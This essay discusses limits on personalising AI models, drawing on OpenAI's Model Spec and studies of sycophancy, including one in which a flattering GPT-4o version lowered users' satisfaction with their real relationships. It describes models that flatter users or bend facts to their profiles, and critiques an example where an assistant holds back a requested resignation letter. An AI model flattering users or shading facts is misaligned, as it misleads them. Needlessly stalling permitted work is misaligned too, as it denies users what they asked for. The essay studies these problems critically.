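The rules can also depend on the user's age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for people aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the assistant should, for example, refuse to help teenagers hide harm or to take part in violent immersive role-play with them. An update in August 2026 added guidance on relationships with teenagers and on questions that rest on false premises. These limits are still fixed, because a teenager can't remove them by preferring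 something else.

These documents describe what OpenAI is aiming for. The company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave this way.

### Three difficult requests

The easiest of the hard cases is a user who wants the assistant to agree that the Earth is flat. In OpenAI's example, the assistant mentions the scientific consensus and asks why the user brought it up. If the user simply insists, the assistant repeats that scientists disagree and adds that it isn't there to persuade anyone. The user's preference affects how long the assistant argues, but not what it presents as true.

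Deciding what should stay the same is harder when a user explicitly tells the assistant to agree. Honesty is a user-level rule, so users can override it, often harmlessly. Someone writing satire can ask for invented government statistics because nobody in the conversation expects them to be true. In another of OpenAI's examples, a frustrated user doesn't want to hear both sides of an issue. The assistant agrees to take the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation and says the user can ask for the same in future ones. But a request that carries over into future conversations looks a lot like personalisation, which isn't supposed to override honesty or objectivity.

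A reasonable solution is to let users choose the task, such as a one-sided essay, a role-play or a story set on a flat Earth. But when they sincerely ask whether something is true, they should get the same answer as everyone else.

Suppose a user told the assistant months ago to be brutal about their writing. They have since lost their job, and now they share an essay with three serious faults. Harshness is a matter of style, so it can vary. But the assistant should name all three faults in any tone, because leaving one out to spare the user's feelings would be flattery.

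Whether the assistant should be brutal this week depends on how recently the user asked for it. OpenAI says that a model should generally honour a user's request to be roasted, despite its default rule against abuse. If the user asks for harshness today, withholding it would mean assuming that they can't judge what they can take. If the request is months old, the assistant could give the full criticism in a plain tone and offer a harsher version, which would barely inconvenience a user who still wants harshness. If there are signs that the user may be in danger, the root rule on self-harm takes priority over any preference about tone.

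**Fewer warnings about medicines.** OpenAI lets developers turn off medical disclaimers but not users, so a company building software for hospitals can remove them and a nurse using ChatGPT can't. This seems too strict for general disclaimers, such as a reminder that the assistant isn't a doctor, because they tell the user nothing new after the first reading. A warning that two particular medicines are dangerous together is different, because the user may not know about the danger.

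Learning from ratings would blur this distinction. Suppose someone asks 100 questions about medicines in a year, each answer includes a warning that takes five seconds to read, and only one warning covers a danger they didn't know about. They spend about eight minutes reading warnings and have good reason to find 99 of them annoying. A system trained on their reactions would learn to leave out all 100. A better system would shorten or drop the general disclaimers but keep any warning about a specific danger, whatever the user's ratings suggest.

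### Checking that the facts stay the same

Personalisation can change the facts in an answer even when nobody asks for that. In tests by Hu and colleagues, adding a memory roughly halved GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false claims. Models also did badly on the deliberately difficult cases in PersistBench. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. Training that targets either style or content can change the other as well.

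An average accuracy score can hide a large loss of accuracy for a minority of users. Suppose a model answers 95% of factual questions correctly for 90% of users, but only 60% for the other 10%, whose profiles contain strong false beliefs. Its overall accuracy is still 91.5%, so a developer who looked only at that figure might accept the small overall loss without noticing the much larger one in that group. Simulations by Williams and colleagues revealed a similar safety problem, in which a model encouraged harmful choices only in the 2% of users who approved of them.

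A more direct test is to ask the same factual question under many profiles and count how often the substance of the answer changes. OpenAI uses this idea in a fairness example, where students called Mike and Maria submit the same proof and should get the same score. The test could use pairs of profiles that differ only in a belief, an occupation or a liking for praise. Some differences between the answers would be legitimate, such as more technical detail for a doctor, so someone would have to check whether the facts, the score or the important warnings had changed.

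### Three weeks with an assistant that agrees

Agreement can also affect people when no factual question is involved. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies in which 3,075 people in the United States discussed personal situations with versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views and reasoning. The neutral version presented several perspectives, and a second processing step removed any remaining validating language. Two of the studies also included a version that challenged the user. All the versions had the same instructions about tone, so the studies compared agreement, not friendliness.

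In one study, participants considered emotional support and validation much more important from someone close to them than from an AI, but practical advice about equally important from either. In a second study, people rated a sycophantic version of an AI higher than a neutral version for emotional support and validation, and about the same for practical advice. The sycophantic version therefore provided more of what people want mainly from friends and family, without seeming more informative.

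After one conversation with the sycophantic version, people also expected it to take slightly more effort to get a friend, relative or partner to understand them. They were more likely to feel that they had talked about the problem enough.

The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it, and a control group had none. Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group had a weaker preference for asking friends and family for advice rather than the assistant (0.37 points lower on a seven-point scale). They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people.

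Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an assistant that makes people feel understood without effort raises the standard by which they judge everyone else. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other humans than by the assistant, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. A statistical analysis linked this narrower gap to about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. That analysis is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers randomly assigned the assistants but not how understood people felt.

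The effects are fairly small, and might be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers chose topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, and most commercial assistants are probably more validating than the neutral version. The versions also made no detectable difference to people's emotional wellbeing. But the study lasted only three weeks, and the assistants remembered nothing between conversations. A personalised assistant could remember users' problems and might make them feel even better understood.

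It isn't clear whether a chatbot's agreement becomes less appealing over time. Participants in this study felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic version, but those in the earlier month-long trial of friendlier chatbots felt less and less understood.

In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was the most popular, and 54.6% chose it, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

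Training a shared model on choices like these would amplify the majority's preference. People who like the sycophantic version best should also choose it over either alternative alone, so it would win at least 54.6% of pairwise comparisons. If two answers start out equally likely and τ is 0.1, as in the earlier examples, the trained model would give the sycophantic answer at least 86% of the time. As in the simulations with validation-seekers, personalisation would help only the people who prefer something else. Reducing sycophancy for everyone would therefore require a limit that doesn't depend on preferences.

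### Protecting users from their own choices

Such a limit is paternalistic if it stops adults from having a kind of conversation that they want and that mainly affects them. OpenAI gives a good reason to be wary of such paternalism. If the company trained its models to obey only the instructions they considered good for society, it would be making moral decisions for a huge number of people.

Refusing to personalise also leaves users with other people's tastes. Kirk and colleagues point out that the preferences behind a shared model often came from fewer than 100 paid raters, who followed a company's guidelines. A difference of 0.19 points in average social satisfaction also seems a weak reason to take an agreeable assistant away from somebody who finds it comforting after a hard day.

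The case for limits on personalisation is that people may choose something now that they would reject if they knew its effects. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, since most people chose the sycophantic version even after trying the alternatives. They think prevention will depend mainly on how developers design the models.

Their experiment doesn't quite establish this. The participants chose after three exchanges with each version, and nobody had told them what three weeks of sycophancy might do to their satisfaction with other people. In a better test, researchers would explain those results to participants, let them choose, and ask them a month later whether they were glad of their choice. If most informed users still wanted the sycophantic version and didn't regret it, the argument for overruling them would be much weaker. Ibrahim and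 colleagues recommend testing whether warnings and greater transparency change what people choose.

An assistant can also raise a concern without overruling the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user is fed up with their job, plans to quit the next day and asks for a resignation letter. In the approved answer, the assistant does not write the letter straight away, but reminds the user that they wanted a stable income and were saving for a home. OpenAI says that once the user understands such a concern, the assistant should respect their decision.

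This is a thoughtful use of memory, but it assumes the user still has the old goal, and they may have found another job or given up on buying a home. Writing the letter also commits them to nothing until they send it, so the assistant could include the reminder and the letter in the same answer. Pausing is easier to justify when the assistant itself is about to do something irreversible, such as sending the letter.

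OpenAI's root rule on human relationships is harder to reconcile with users' right to choose, because no adult can opt out of it, however long they have wanted an exclusive AI companion. The rule mainly prevents the assistant from encouraging people to withdraw from others. It does not ban warm or affectionate conversation, and the evidence of harm so far would hardly justify such a ban. In one example, a user is thinking of dropping all their friends, and the assistant sympathises but suggests talking to them. Users who want to be alone can still choose to be, but the assistant must not push them towards it.

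A temporary setting may be a good compromise for preferences that people might regret. A user could ask for an assistant that takes their side, get it for that conversation, and return to the default the next day. Asking again would take a few seconds if they still wanted it, and a user who wanted it only because of one bad evening wouldn't have to remember to turn it off.
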